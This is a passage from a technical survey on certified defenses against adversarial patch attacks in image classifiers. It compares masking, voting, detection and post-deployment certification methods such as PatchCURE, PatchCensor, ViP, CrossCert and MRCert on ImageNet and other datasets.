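The 14 × 2 version at k = 12 is 90 times faster than the accurate setting of PatchCleanser, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower and its certified accuracy is 16.9 points lower. The 14 × 1 version is almost as fast and has better certified accuracy. It is a single-pass network with fourteen isolated columns, which neither Salman and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues had tested. However, it combines the columns by double masking instead of a vote.

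Xiang and colleagues claim that PatchCURE has the best accuracy at every speed. The one exception in their table is the fast setting of PatchCleanser, which certifies more images than PatchCURE with 14 × 1 windows at k = 0 and is 50% faster. They count PatchCleanser as a special case of PatchCURE, which makes the claim true by definition at that speed.

The comparison is less fair to the column votes. The accurate setting needs 52 times as many operations as an undefended ViT-Base but ran 240 times slower. One image took 1,577 milliseconds, or 7.0 milliseconds for each of its 224 columns, which is close to the 7.5 milliseconds an ordinary pass over a whole image takes. The program therefore seems to have processed the columns one at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Salman and colleagues processed columns in large batches and measured a slowdown of about 62 times for the same setting.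 ECViT has the same operation count and nearly the same single-image time, so its row probably understates its speed too.

The fast column vote's operation count suggests it could reach about 53 images per second. PatchCURE with 14 × 2 windows at k = 9 runs at 58.4 images per second, and its clean and certified accuracy are both over 12 points higher. A better pretrained network may account for about 2 of those points, so PatchCURE seems to have a real advantage at that speed.

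### The older rule in PatchGuard

PatchGuard also runs a network with small receptive fields once and then removes suspicious features, but chooses them differently. Its ImageNet version uses BagNet-17, a ResNet-50 in which many filters cover a single cell. Each feature has a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels, with centers 8 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most a 6 by 6 block of the 26 by 26 features.

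Each feature gives an amount of evidence for every class, and PatchGuard sets negative amounts to zero. For each class, it finds the 6-by-6 block with the most evidence for that class, removes the block and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the largest remaining total.

An attacker who wants the label "cat" has to add evidence for it inside the corrupted block. If that block then has the most evidence for "cat", the defense removes it. If another block has more, the defense removes at least as much evidence as the attacker added. Either way, the remaining evidence for "cat" is no more than the clean image has outside the corrupted block. The attacker can also erase all the evidence for the true class in the corrupted block, and the defense then removes another block.

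Write E_c(w) for the clean evidence for class c outside block w, and E_c(w, v) for the evidence outside both w and v. PatchGuard certifies an image with true label y if

E_y(w, v) > E_c(w) for all blocks w and v and every other class c.

The condition is strict because it removes two blocks of evidence from the true class but only one from the competing class. Double masking applied to the same evidence removes both blocks from every class, so it only requires E_y(w, v) > E_c(w, v). Because evidence is never negative, E_c(w, v) can't exceed E_c(w), so double masking certifies every image that PatchGuard does, and usually more.

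Xiang and colleagues tested both rules on the same three windowed transformers, at nearly the same speed.

| Windows | PatchGuard's rule, clean | PatchGuard's rule, certified | Double masking, clean | Double masking, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| 14 × 1 | 75.2% | 29.9% | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| 2 × 2 | 69.6% | 33.0% | 71.3% | 46.8% |

PatchGuard's rule does worst with the largest windows, where the true class can lose the evidence from four of seven windows while its rival loses it from only two. With 2 × 2 windows, certified accuracy is 26.0% for the original PatchGuard and 46.8% for PatchCURE. The new network accounts for 7 of those 21 points and double masking for the other 14. Training may explain some of the 14-point difference, because Xiang and colleagues trained their networks with random masks on the tokens at the split, which suits double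 masking. *PatchGuard* reports that its own training method raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0%.

### Patches larger than the mask

PatchGuard's certificate fails completely if the patch is larger than the defense was built for. Salman and colleagues list 32.3% certified accuracy for the version built for a 1% patch, and 0% for the same version against 2% and 3% patches. The version built for 3% certifies 19.7% at all three sizes. A 39-pixel patch, 3% of the image, can corrupt a block of 7 by 7 features. If the defense removes 6 by 6 of them, at least 13 corrupted features remain. PatchGuard puts no upper limit on the evidence in a feature, so the proof has to allow for unlimited evidence for the wrong class in those that remain, and the proof fails for every image.

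Choosing too large a mask does much less harm. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, PatchGuard certifies 89.0% of images against a 1% patch when the mask is sized for that patch, and 86.0% when it is sized for a 4.5% patch.

PatchCURE also needs an upper limit on patch size, but the size of its masks depends on how many windows a patch can touch. With 32-pixel windows, a patch from 2 to 33 pixels wide can touch at most two windows along an axis, so the certificate for a 32-pixel patch also covers a 33-pixel one and is no stronger for a 23-pixel one. A 34-pixel patch can touch three and needs larger masks. Windows that span the full height of the image also protect against patches of any height, as a column vote does.

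Wide windows work much less well against large patches. Against a 64-pixel patch, each mask for 14 × 2 windows has to hide three of the seven windows, so two masks can hide 168 of the 196 tokens. With 2 × 2 windows, two masks hide at most 72 tokens. Xiang and colleagues tested patches up to 192 pixels wide and found that certified accuracy fell fastest for 14 × 2 windows at k = 12. PatchCleanser, which masks pixels directly, performed best against large patches but was far slower.

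Defending against two separate patches requires extra masked predictions, but PatchCURE can compute them quickly when every layer uses windows. With 2 × 2 windows at k = 12, it certifies 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches and processes 164.6 images per second.

The speedup reduces certified accuracy more on some other datasets. On CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to 224 pixels, the 14 × 2 version at k = 12 certifies 67.6% of images against a 2% patch, compared with 86.5% for PatchCleanser and 76.4% for ECViT. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the version at k = 6 has 95.7% clean accuracy but certifies only 33.8% of images. As with speed-limit signs, a mask over a few columns can probably hide the digit that determines the label.

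## Raising an alarm when masked predictions disagree

Double masking uses its second round to decide which of several conflicting labels is right. If a system can send a suspicious image to a person or fall back on a cautious default, the defender can skip the second round and raise an alarm whenever the masked copies disagree. One round of masks is enough for certified detection, but not for certified recovery of the correct label.

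### Why one round is enough

*PatchCensor* applies a simple form of this rule to a vision transformer.

1. Classify the whole image x and call the label f(x).
2. Hide a small square window of tokens at each of its k possible positions in turn, and classify the remaining tokens. Call the labels f₁(x) to f_k(x).
3. If all k + 1 labels agree, return the label without an alarm. Otherwise, return f(x) with an alarm.

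Suppose every label for a clean image x is y, and an attacker adds a patch to make x′. At some position j, the window hides all the tokens that the patch touches. The network then works from the same tokens as it would for the clean image, so

f_j(x′) = f_j(x) = y.

If the patch has changed the label of the whole image, f(x′) conflicts with f_j(x′), and the defense raises an alarm. Even an attacker who controls all the other labels can't remove this conflict. PatchCensor keeps the hidden tokens in the input and stops the other tokens from attending to them, which has the same effect on the label as dropping them.

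In the earlier cat and dog example, a single round could not recover the label because two different attacked images produced the same set of labels. A detector doesn't have to tell the two images apart, because it correctly raises an alarm for both.

### Counting the windows

The window has to be as wide as the largest number of tokens a patch can touch along each axis. A 32-pixel patch can touch three, so the window is 3 by 3 tokens and has (14 − 3 + 1)² = 144 possible positions in the 14-by-14 grid.

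PatchCensor has the same formula for the number of positions, but its formula for the window width, ⌈p/16⌉ + 1 tokens for a patch p pixels wide, is slightly too cautious. In 2022, Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, gave the exact width,

⌈(p − 1)/16⌉ + 1.

Both formulas give 3 for a 32-pixel patch. For a 33-pixel patch, the first gives 4 and the second gives 3. The second is correct because a patch that starts on the last pixel of one token ends on the last pixel of the third. The 3-by-3 window covers all patches from 18 to 33 pixels wide, so these detectors have the same certified accuracy for patches that occupy 1% and 2% of the image. A 3% patch needs a 4-by-4 token window, which has 121 possible positions.

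With 144 windows, the defense does about 138 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. A transformer with 32-pixel squares needs far less. Its 7-by-7 grid has a quarter as many tokens, and a 32-pixel patch touches at most 2 by 2 of them, so there are only 36 window positions. *PatchCensor* reports similar certified accuracy for the two square sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images.

### Minority Reports

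McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) introduced certified detection of patches in *Minority Reports Defense*, using convolutional networks on small images. To defend against a 5-pixel patch, they move a 7-pixel gray square across the image one pixel at a time and make a prediction at each position, for a total of 26 × 26 = 676 predictions on a CIFAR-10 image. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it hides the patch completely in at least nine neighboring positions, which form a 3-by-3 group.

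For every such group, the defense discards the lowest of the nine confidence scores for a class and averages the rest. If the average reaches a threshold, the group votes for that class, and if no class reaches it, the group abstains. The defense raises an alarm if there are votes for two different classes.

A certificate requires every group to vote for the same class on the clean image. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one group hides it and still votes for that class, so any group that votes for a different class raises an alarm. If a group abstains on the clean image, there is no certificate, because an attacker might put the patch in the area that group hides and win all the remaining votes without raising an alarm.

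The threshold controls how many false alarms the defense raises. A high threshold produces many abstentions, which don't raise alarms but prevent certification. The table shows three thresholds on CIFAR-10. McCoyd and colleagues count an alarm on a clean image as an error. Without the defense, their network classifies 92.5% of clean images correctly.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
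|---|---|---|
| low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| medium | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| high | 92.4% | 43.8% |

At the low threshold, the defense loses almost 14 points of clean accuracy, probably nearly all to false alarms. At the high threshold, it raises very few false alarms but guarantees detection of an attack on fewer than half of the images.

For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, the gray square would be 34 pixels wide and have 191 × 191 = 36,481 positions. According to *CrossCert*, running the method on ImageNet would take almost a month. McCoyd and colleagues suggest moving the square in larger steps, but it must still cover the patch in nine positions, so a 16-pixel step would require a square 80 pixels wide. PatchCensor's window needs to cover the patch in only one position, so 48 pixels is wide enough.

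### False alarms on ImageNet

PatchCensor first appeared in 2021 as *Zero-Shot Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches with Vision Transformers*. "Zero-shot" means it uses a pretrained transformer without further training. *ViP* uses the same rule with better pretrained networks, DeiT and MAE, and drops the hidden tokens. The table gives results in percent for a 32-pixel patch. Clean accuracy here does not take alarms into account.

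| Detector and network | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCensor, ViT-Base | 81.8 | 67.2 | 26.5 |
| PatchCensor, ViT-Base with further training | 82.7 | 69.4 | 24.1 |
| PatchCensor's windows, ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 56.0 | 39.8 |
| ViP, DeiT-Base | 81.9 | 71.4 | 10.5 to 28.6 |
| ViP, MAE-Base | 83.7 | 74.6 | 9.1 to 25.4 |

Li and colleagues don't list alarm rates, but the other two columns set limits on them. With MAE, 9.1% of the images get the right label but no certificate, so they must trigger an alarm. The 16.3% with a wrong label may or may not trigger one, so the alarm rate is between 9.1% and 25.4%. If the pattern is like PatchCensor's, it is about a fifth. *CrossCert* reran both detectors and found certified accuracies of 66.2% for PatchCensor and 74.0% for ViP, close to the original figures.

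PatchCensor's clean accuracy of 81.8% counts correct labels even when they come with an alarm. Only 67.2% of clean images get the right label and no alarm. This equals the certified accuracy because PatchCensor uses the same rule to withhold an alarm and to certify an image. Another 14.6% get the right label with an alarm, 11.9% get a wrong label with an alarm, and 6.3% get a wrong label and no alarm. Under the accounting used by McCoyd and colleagues, PatchCensor's clean accuracy would be 67.2%.

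Almost half of the false alarms are still useful because they are on images that the network mislabels. The network correctly labels 91% of the clean images that raise no alarm.

Larger patches and smaller details make false alarms more common. For a patch that covers a quarter of the image, PatchCensor certifies 37.1% of ImageNet images and raises an alarm on 60.9% of clean ones. For a patch that covers 2% of the image, it raises an alarm on 58.7% of clean German traffic sign images. Training the network on images with hidden squares lowers the false alarm rate on these signs to 28.8% and raises certified accuracy from 40.9% to 70.3%.

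### More certificates in exchange for more alarms

A detector can also certify images whose masked copies disagree, if it raises an alarm more readily. HiCert, a method from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image or has a confidence below a fixed limit. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below that limit.

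The proof again uses the copy in which the mask hides the patch. If the prediction on that copy is correct, it conflicts with any wrong label the attacker produces. If the prediction is wrong, its confidence is low, which raises an alarm by itself.

HiCert also has a stricter goal than PatchCensor and ViP. Its certificate guarantees an alarm for every patched version of an image that gets a wrong label, while theirs guarantee one only when the patch changes the label. If the network already misreads a clean sign and raises an alarm, a patch could silence the alarm and leave the wrong label in place, which is not a successful attack under PatchCensor and ViP's definition.

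On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Zhou and colleagues report a gap of 0.1 points between clean and certified accuracy for HiCert, compared with 9.1 for ViP. But HiCert can raise an alarm on a clean image that it certifies, which is impossible under PatchCensor's rule. A detector that raised an alarm on every image would certify all of them, so HiCert's certified accuracy means little without its false alarm rate. PatchGuard++, an earlier detector, instead ignores disagreement from copies with low confidence, which results in fewer false alarms but also fewer certificates.

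### Detection and recovery in one framework

In *ViP*, Li and colleagues use the same kind of theorem for certified detection and for recovery by voting. In both cases, the defender classifies a fixed set of partly hidden copies of the image. Detection is certified if all copies of the clean image get the same label and every allowed patch would leave at least one copy's label unchanged. The recovery theorem extends the 2Δ rule of derandomized smoothing to any set of copies. Both theorems generalize known results, and the practical gain in *ViP* comes mainly from using MAE, a network pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

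The MAE network has 75.8% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified recovery at 2% under the same column vote that Salman and colleagues used, with 37-pixel columns, compared with 73.2% and 38.2% for their ViT-Base. A larger MAE network with 19-pixel columns and a stride of 5 reaches 74.1% and 45.4%. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on columns for these results but used the pretrained network unchanged for detection, so the framework doesn't provide both the recovery and detection guarantees from one set of predictions.

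They also tried a faster detector that drops full-height bands of tokens. For a 32-pixel patch, the band is three tokens wide and has 12 possible positions instead of 144. Each band hides more than a fifth of the image, but certified detection falls only from 74.6% to 70.6%. For patches up to 17 pixels wide, the time per image falls from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

### Detecting two patches

Two patches can be at opposite ends of the image, where no small window hides both. Li and colleagues solve this with one large window that wraps around the edges. Wrapping makes each row a circle of 14 tokens, so the starts of the two patches are at most seven tokens apart horizontally. If each patch touches up to three tokens along an axis, a window of 7 + 3 = 10 tokens always covers both. The same argument applies vertically, so a 10-by-10 window is large enough. Because the window wraps, it can start at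 any of the 196 tokens.

The main drawback of defending against two patches instead of one is lower accuracy. The method makes 196 predictions instead of 144, but each uses only 96 tokens instead of 187, so total computation should be lower if the network drops the hidden tokens. However, the window hides 51% of the image. With the MAE network, certified detection falls from 74.6% for one 32-pixel patch to 33.3% for two. It is 42.0% for two patches of up to 17 pixels each. If each patch can touch seven tokens along an axis, the window covers the whole image and the method stops working.

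Hiding two small windows at once would leave much more of the image visible. The certificate would require the right label under every pair of masks, which is the same condition double masking uses to recover from *one* patch. PatchCleanser's ViT meets this condition on 62.1% of ImageNet images for 32-pixel patches, so a detector that raised an alarm unless all 666 masked predictions agreed would certify 62.1% of images against two such patches. PatchCleanser's network and training differ from ViP's, which may explain some of the gap, but the large window probably explains most of it. The two-window detector would need over three times as many predictions as ViP.

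### Cross-checking two recovery defenses

The detectors above may still raise an alarm on a certified image under attack, even if its label has not changed. *CrossCert* also guarantees that some images keep their label and trigger no alarm, whatever the patch contains. It calls this unwavering certification.

CrossCert runs double masking and a column vote on the same image. It returns the label from double masking and raises an alarm if the vote gives a different one. If both defenses certify recovery of a clean image with the same label, both will return that label for every patched version, so none of those versions will trigger the alarm.

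CrossCert also raises an alarm if no masked copy passes the second-round test. In ordinary double masking, a patched version of a certified image can get the right label even when no tested copy passes, but then nothing shows that the label is more than a guess. CrossCert therefore tests all the first-round copies, including those with the majority label. For a certified image, the copy that hides the patch always passes, so the image never triggers this alarm.

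Certified detection only requires that a patch can't change the label without raising an alarm. If double masking certifies the image, its label can't change. If only the vote certifies the image, and both defenses agree on the clean image, a wrong label from double masking will conflict with the vote and raise an alarm. CrossCert extends this to images that neither defense certifies. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels that an attacker might get from each defense without an alarm. If the two lists have no label in common at any position, the attacker can't make the defenses agree on a wrong label.

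With ViT-Base on ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image, CrossCert has 81.8% clean accuracy, 63.2% certified detection and 39.5% unwavering certification. The certified accuracy of a column vote alone limits unwavering certification, which comes close to that limit. On CIFAR-10, with a 0.4% patch, unwavering certification reaches 78.8%.

This improves on a pure detector, which can't guarantee for any image that an attack won't trigger an alarm. The gain over double masking is less clear. Double masking never raises alarms, so each of its recovery certificates already guarantees the right label without one. In its original tests, it certified 62.1% of images. CrossCert's detection certificates cover every image that its own double masking certifies, but probably only one or two percentage points more, and far fewer images are guaranteed not to trigger an alarm under attack. CrossCert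 may still detect attacks on images without a certificate, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is useful only if the system has a better way to handle the image. *PatchCensor* suggests that a driver could take over from a driving assistant, or the car could act conservatively. If one image in 1,000 contained a patch, PatchCensor would raise about 265 false alarms for each attack it could catch. A person checking the alarms would soon expect every one to be false.

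*PatchCleanser* points out that an attacker can always force Minority Reports to raise an alarm and abstain. An ordinary attack is enough, because the certificate guarantees that any patch that fools the network on a certified image will set off the alarm. For example, a sticker on a road sign could make a car hand over control every time it passes.

In other settings, a forced alarm works against the attacker. Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint where people receive less scrutiny if a face recognition system identifies them without raising an alarm. Someone wearing a patch to pass as another person gains nothing from an alarm, because it leads to a closer inspection.

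Certified detection rates can't be compared directly with certified recovery rates, because an attacker can force alarms. ViP's 74.6% is the share of images on which an attacker can't produce a wrong label without raising an alarm, while the column vote's 38.2% is the share on which the system still returns the right label by itself. ViP's higher rate therefore doesn't mean that it can keep working on more images during an attack.

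Even with the same masks, the comparison depends on how one counts false alarms. In the ImageNet test where Minority Reports reached 74.3% certified accuracy, *PatchCleanser* also reports a setting where Minority Reports had about the same clean accuracy as double masking, 84%. At that setting, its certified accuracy was only about 60%, similar to that of double masking, so detection was no easier to certify than recovery.

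Detection seems to have an advantage over voting when the object is small. On the fifth of ImageNet images with the smallest objects, *PatchCensor* reports 51.0% certified detection, compared with 11.0% certified recovery for derandomized smoothing. Part of this difference comes from *PatchCensor*'s easier goal and better network, but a narrow column is also likely to miss a small object, while masking a small window usually leaves it visible.

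The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence of a correct label than the detector's certified accuracy suggests, because the certificate applies only if the clean image passes the test. *PatchCensor* gives an example with windows of 4 by 4 tokens, which produce 122 labels including the one for the whole image. A clean picture of a mud turtle received 69 votes for mud turtle and 53 for terrapin, so it raised an alarm. After the attack, all 122 votes were for terrapin, and the image passed with the wrong label. This doesn't violate the proof, since the clean picture never had a certificate, but a system that receives only the attacked picture can't check whether the clean one had a certificate.

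## Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The mud turtle example points to a limitation of all the certified accuracies given so far. Researchers, including Saha and colleagues, compute them from clean test images with known labels. A deployed system has no label to compare with, and the image it receives may already contain a patch.

If new images resemble the test set, certified accuracy estimates how often a new *clean* image could withstand a patch. It doesn't show whether the predicted label for a particular incoming image can be trusted.

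### A certificate for the received image

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that certified recovery can close this gap. In semantic segmentation a network labels every pixel, but the argument applies equally to classifying whole images.

Let z be the received image and x its clean original, which the system never sees. If there is a patch, z differs from x only inside one patch region. But then x also differs from z only inside that region, so x is one of the images that a patch could make from z. In the earlier notation, x belongs to A(z). The defender runs the usual recovery check on z as though it were clean. If the check succeeds, every image in A(z) gets the same label, including x, so

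g(x) = g(z).

A post-deployment certificate proves that the defense would have returned the same label without a patch, and the defender doesn't need to know whether the image contains one.

A vote over columns can provide such a certificate from the votes the defense has already counted on z. The defense only has to check that the winning class leads by more than 2Δ. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50, so a received image with a vote of 170 to 54 has a certificate because the lead of 116 exceeds 100.

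Certified detection can't do the same. If the detection check succeeds on z, the proof shows only that x either has the same label as z or raises an alarm. The system doesn't have x, so it can't check whether x would raise an alarm. In the mud turtle example, the attacked picture passed the check with the label "terrapin", and the clean picture would have raised an alarm.

### Keeping the certificate after an attack

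An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to remove the certificate. Suppose the vote on the clean image is 170 to 54 and a patch flips 50 votes, making it 120 to 104. The label is still correct, but a lead of 16 is too small to certify that a patch hasn't changed it.

*MRCert* (Zhou et al.) calls a clean image round-trip certified if the image and every patched version of it can be certified. In a vote, a patch can reduce the winner's lead over any rival by at most 2Δ. The patched image needs a lead of more than 2Δ to be certified, so a lead of more than 4Δ on the clean image is enough for round-trip certification.

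Yatsura and colleagues derive the same threshold differently. Adding a second patch to an attacked image gives an image with two patches, so they require the label to stay the same under any two patches on the clean image. Their defense makes K partly hidden copies of the image, fills in the missing parts with an image-completion network, segments each copy and takes a vote at every pixel. If one patch can affect T copies, their theorem certifies a pixel against N patches when all K copies agree and K ≥ 2NT + 1. For two patches, K must be at least 4T + 1. A unanimous vote has a lead of K, and T plays the role of Δ, so the condition is again a lead of more than 4Δ.

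The algorithm certifies a pixel only if all the copies agree, so a patch that changes a single vote removes the certificate, even though the label is still safe. To issue these certificates on attacked images, it would need to require a lead of more than 2T votes instead of unanimity. If the vote was unanimous before the attack, the lead afterward is at least K − 2T, which is more than 2T when K ≥ 4T + 1.

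The stronger condition is hard to meet. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, the lead must exceed 200 of the 224 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the narrowest sufficient result is 213 to 11, compared with 163 to 61 for an ordinary certificate. Even a unanimous vote isn't enough for patches wider than 37 pixels, including the standard 3% patch. Yatsura and colleagues tested their two-patch condition only on what they call a toy example, a patch covering 0.1% of the image. On ADE20K, a dataset of scene photographs, the condition held and the predicted class was correct for 42.0% of pixels. Their ordinary certificate held for 46.2% of pixels with a patch of five times the area.

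### Why two rounds of masking are not enough

Double masking has much higher clean accuracy than voting, so the same kind of certificate would be useful for it. The certificate in *PatchCleanser* requires the classifier to predict the correct label under every pair of masks. The correct label of a received image is unknown, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with f(z), the base classifier's label for the unmasked image. They show that if a patch changes the classifier's label for a certified image, this check always fails on the patched image.

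Suppose the clean image x has a certificate, so all its masked copies have the label y. A patch turns x into x′, and the classifier gives the unmasked x′ a different label, f(x′). One mask in the set hides the patch. With that mask applied, x′ is identical to x, so the classifier labels it y. The check fails because it requires every masked copy of x′ to have the label f(x′). Double masking still returns y for x′, but it can't certify that answer.

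The result depends partly on the comparison with the unmasked image. *CrossCert* requires only that all the twice-masked copies have the same label, which is all the proof of double masking needs. Under this condition, x′ could keep its certificate if the patch fooled the classifier only when nothing was masked. But changing the label of one masked copy would remove the certificate, and most masks leave at least part of the patch visible, so this exception should rarely help the defender.

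Adding more masks to the same procedure doesn't solve the problem. A version of double masking for two patches checks copies with up to four masks, and it can recover the right label for a clean image with two patches added. But it still certifies an image only if all the copies get the same label, and the copies of an attacked image don't.

### MRCert's nested tests

MRCert uses different tests for images that look clean and images that look attacked. It finds a label in four steps. The same mask may be used more than once on a copy, so a condition on copies with several masks also covers copies with fewer.

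1. If every copy with two masks has the label f(z), return f(z).
2. Otherwise, look for a mask A such that adding any two further masks never changes the label of the copy with A. If there is one, return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for two different masks A and B such that adding any two further masks never changes the label of the copy with both. If there is such a pair, return that label.
4. Otherwise, return f(z).

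The first step separates images that appear clean from those that may be under attack. If the clean original keeps its label under every pair of masks, a patched image whose unmasked label has changed can't pass, because some mask hides the patch and restores the original label. One mask at a time would be enough for a single patch, but the step uses two because a certificate for an already attacked image must also cover a second patch. Failing this step doesn't prove an image contains a patch, since a mask over the main object can also change the label of a clean image.

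The second step looks for a mask that hides the only patch. If the image has two patches and mask A hides neither, adding one more mask might always leave a patch visible, so the attacker could keep the wrong label throughout. If two masks are added instead, at least one of the possible pairs hides both patches and reveals the original label. The third step looks for two masks that hide two patches, and adds two more to guard against the same attack. The fourth step has no guarantee.

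MRCert then decides whether the label gets a certificate:

- After step 1, every copy with three masks must have the label f(z).
- After step 2, there must be a mask A such that adding any three further masks never changes the label of the copy with A.
- After steps 3 and 4, there is no certificate.

The second condition is the one that certifies attacked images. Suppose it holds with a mask A and a label y, and an attacker adds another patch, which mask B hides. Whichever masks a step starts from, the copies it checks include one with both A and B on it. This copy shows none of the new patch, so the condition guarantees that its label is y. No other label can therefore pass any of the first three steps. If A and B are different, they pass step 3, so the defense never reaches step 4. If A hides the new patch by itself, step 2 finds it. The defense therefore returns y whatever the new patch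 contains, and by the earlier argument y is also the label of the clean original.

An image is round-trip certified if every copy of the clean image with four masks has the label f(x). After an attack, one mask hides the patch, and adding any three others gives a copy identical to a four-mask copy of the clean image, so the attacked image meets the condition for certification. Ordinary double masking has the same four-mask requirement for recovering from two patches. MRCert gets a new guarantee from this requirement by changing how the defense chooses and certifies a label.

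Zhou and colleagues point out that swapping steps 2 and 3 would mean a clean image needed consistent labels under four masks, instead of three, to get even an ordinary certificate.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, which masks tokens inside the network, and with CrossCert's vote over 19-pixel columns. MRCert and PatchCURE used the same trained network, with windows one token wide and a split after the sixth layer. The table gives percentages for clean test images. A 16-pixel patch covers 0.5% of the image, and a 32-pixel patch covers 2%.

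| Patch width | Defense | Clean | Certified | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Column vote | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | not possible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels | Column vote | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | not possible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert has almost the same clean accuracy as PatchCURE and is about 10 points more accurate than the vote. It also has the highest round-trip accuracy at both patch sizes. However, its ordinary certificate requires three masks instead of PatchCURE's two, which lowers certified accuracy by 5.7 points for the smaller patch and 13.9 for the larger one. Against the 32-pixel patch, MRCert certifies slightly fewer clean images than the vote does.

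Round-trip accuracy falls steeply because four masks can hide most of the image. Under PatchCURE's masking rules, each mask hides two of the fourteen token columns for a 16-pixel patch and three for a 32-pixel patch, so four masks can hide eight columns for the smaller patch and twelve for the larger. With the larger patch, the classifier may have to classify the image from two columns, a seventh of its area. The network was also trained only on images with one or two masks, so training it with more might help.

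The choice of windows may have made the 32-pixel result worse than necessary. Zhou and colleagues write that they rejected the other window shapes because the masks for two patches would hide the whole image. That is true of full-height windows two tokens wide, since four masks can hide all seven columns of tokens. But with windows of 2 by 2 tokens, four masks hide at most 16 of the 49 tokens, which would leave much more of the image visible. They ran MRCert only with the one-token-wide windows, so it is unclear how much the 2-by-2 windows would help.

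Far more images keep their certificates on easier datasets. On ImageNette, which has ten distinct classes, MRCert round-trip certifies 66.7% of images against a 32-pixel patch, and the vote certifies 57.3%. On CIFAR-10 the rates are almost equal, at 28.2% for MRCert and 28.6% for the vote, although MRCert's clean accuracy is 8.3 points higher.

### Tests on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random ImageNet images with a gradient-based method. They used 80 random starts of 150 steps each and kept the most damaging patch for each image. The table gives the percentage of these images that received the right label and the percentage that also received a certificate.

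| Patch width | Defense | Right label | Right label and certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | None | 14.6 | none |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 67.6 | 12.8 |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 62.4 | 44.2 |
| 32 pixels | None | 0.0 | none |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 49.0 | 24.8 |

PatchCURE certified a few images on which the attack had failed, but none that the undefended network mislabeled. MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the mislabeled images with the 16-pixel patch and 24.8% of those with the 32-pixel patch.

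MRCert gives up some correct labels in exchange for its certificates. With the 32-pixel patch, its accuracy on attacked images was 13 percentage points lower than PatchCURE's, probably because its second step requires consistent labels under three masks, while PatchCURE's second round requires them under two. PatchCURE is the better choice for a system that needs the right label but not a proof.

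The certified shares are higher than the guaranteed 38.7% and 15.6%, as expected if the test images are typical. But the attack targeted only the shared network, not the steps that choose the label. An adaptive attack could also target the agreement among masked copies, which would bring the results closer to the guaranteed values.

MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set on one NVIDIA 3090 GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier defenses took about as long, with 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 for CrossCert. Those defenses certify a test set once, before deployment, and can then skip certification. A system that relies on post-deployment certificates has to certify every image it receives, which adds about 2.4 seconds to its response time.

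### A stable label can still be wrong

A post-deployment certificate proves that g(z) = g(x), but not that g(x) is the true label. If the defense confidently misclassifies a clean image, it can still issue a valid certificate for the wrong label.

An attacker can use this to make an existing error look trustworthy. Suppose the votes on a clean image favor the wrong label by 120 to 104. The lead of 16 is too small for a certificate, so a cautious system would not act on the label. A patch that flips 50 votes to the same wrong label makes the count 170 to 54, and that label is now certified.

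This kind of attack works only on images that the defense mislabels even when they are clean. As long as the patch stays within the assumed size, the rate of certified errors can't exceed the clean error rate, which is 18.7% for MRCert and 28.6% for the column vote. The security of a post-deployment certificate therefore depends partly on clean accuracy, and MRCert's 10-point advantage in clean accuracy may matter more than its small lead in round-trip accuracy. The published certified accuracies count only correctly labeled images, so they don't show how many certified labels are wrong.

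If the attacker exceeds the assumed limits, the defense can certify a wrong label even for an image it classifies correctly when clean. For example, a clean image might get 140 votes for the right label and 84 for a wrong one. One 32-pixel patch can change the result to 90 to 134, but the wrong label's lead of 44 is too small for a certificate. Two such patches, placed far enough apart, can change it to 40 to 184, and the wrong label's lead of 144 is then large enough to certify. The certificate correctly guarantees that one more patch can't change this image's label, but it doesn't cover the clean original, which differs from this image by two patches.

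In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked defenses against small changes to every pixel. They optimized the changes to produce a wrong label with a strong certificate, exceeding the certified limit but keeping the changes smooth enough to look natural. Against one defense on CIFAR-10, the attacked images had certificates covering an average distance of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images, so a strong certificate didn't show that an image was clean. They didn't test patch defenses, where an attack over the limit would usually be easier for a person to see.

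Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked, since clean and attacked inputs can both have one. Their extreme example is a nearly useless classifier that certifies every input because it always returns the same label. They conclude that the only reliable information for a user is the absence of a certificate. But they are writing about small changes to every pixel. For patches, their conclusion is too strong if the size limit is realistic, because a certificate then proves that any patch in the image hasn't changed the label, even though it can't show whether there is one.

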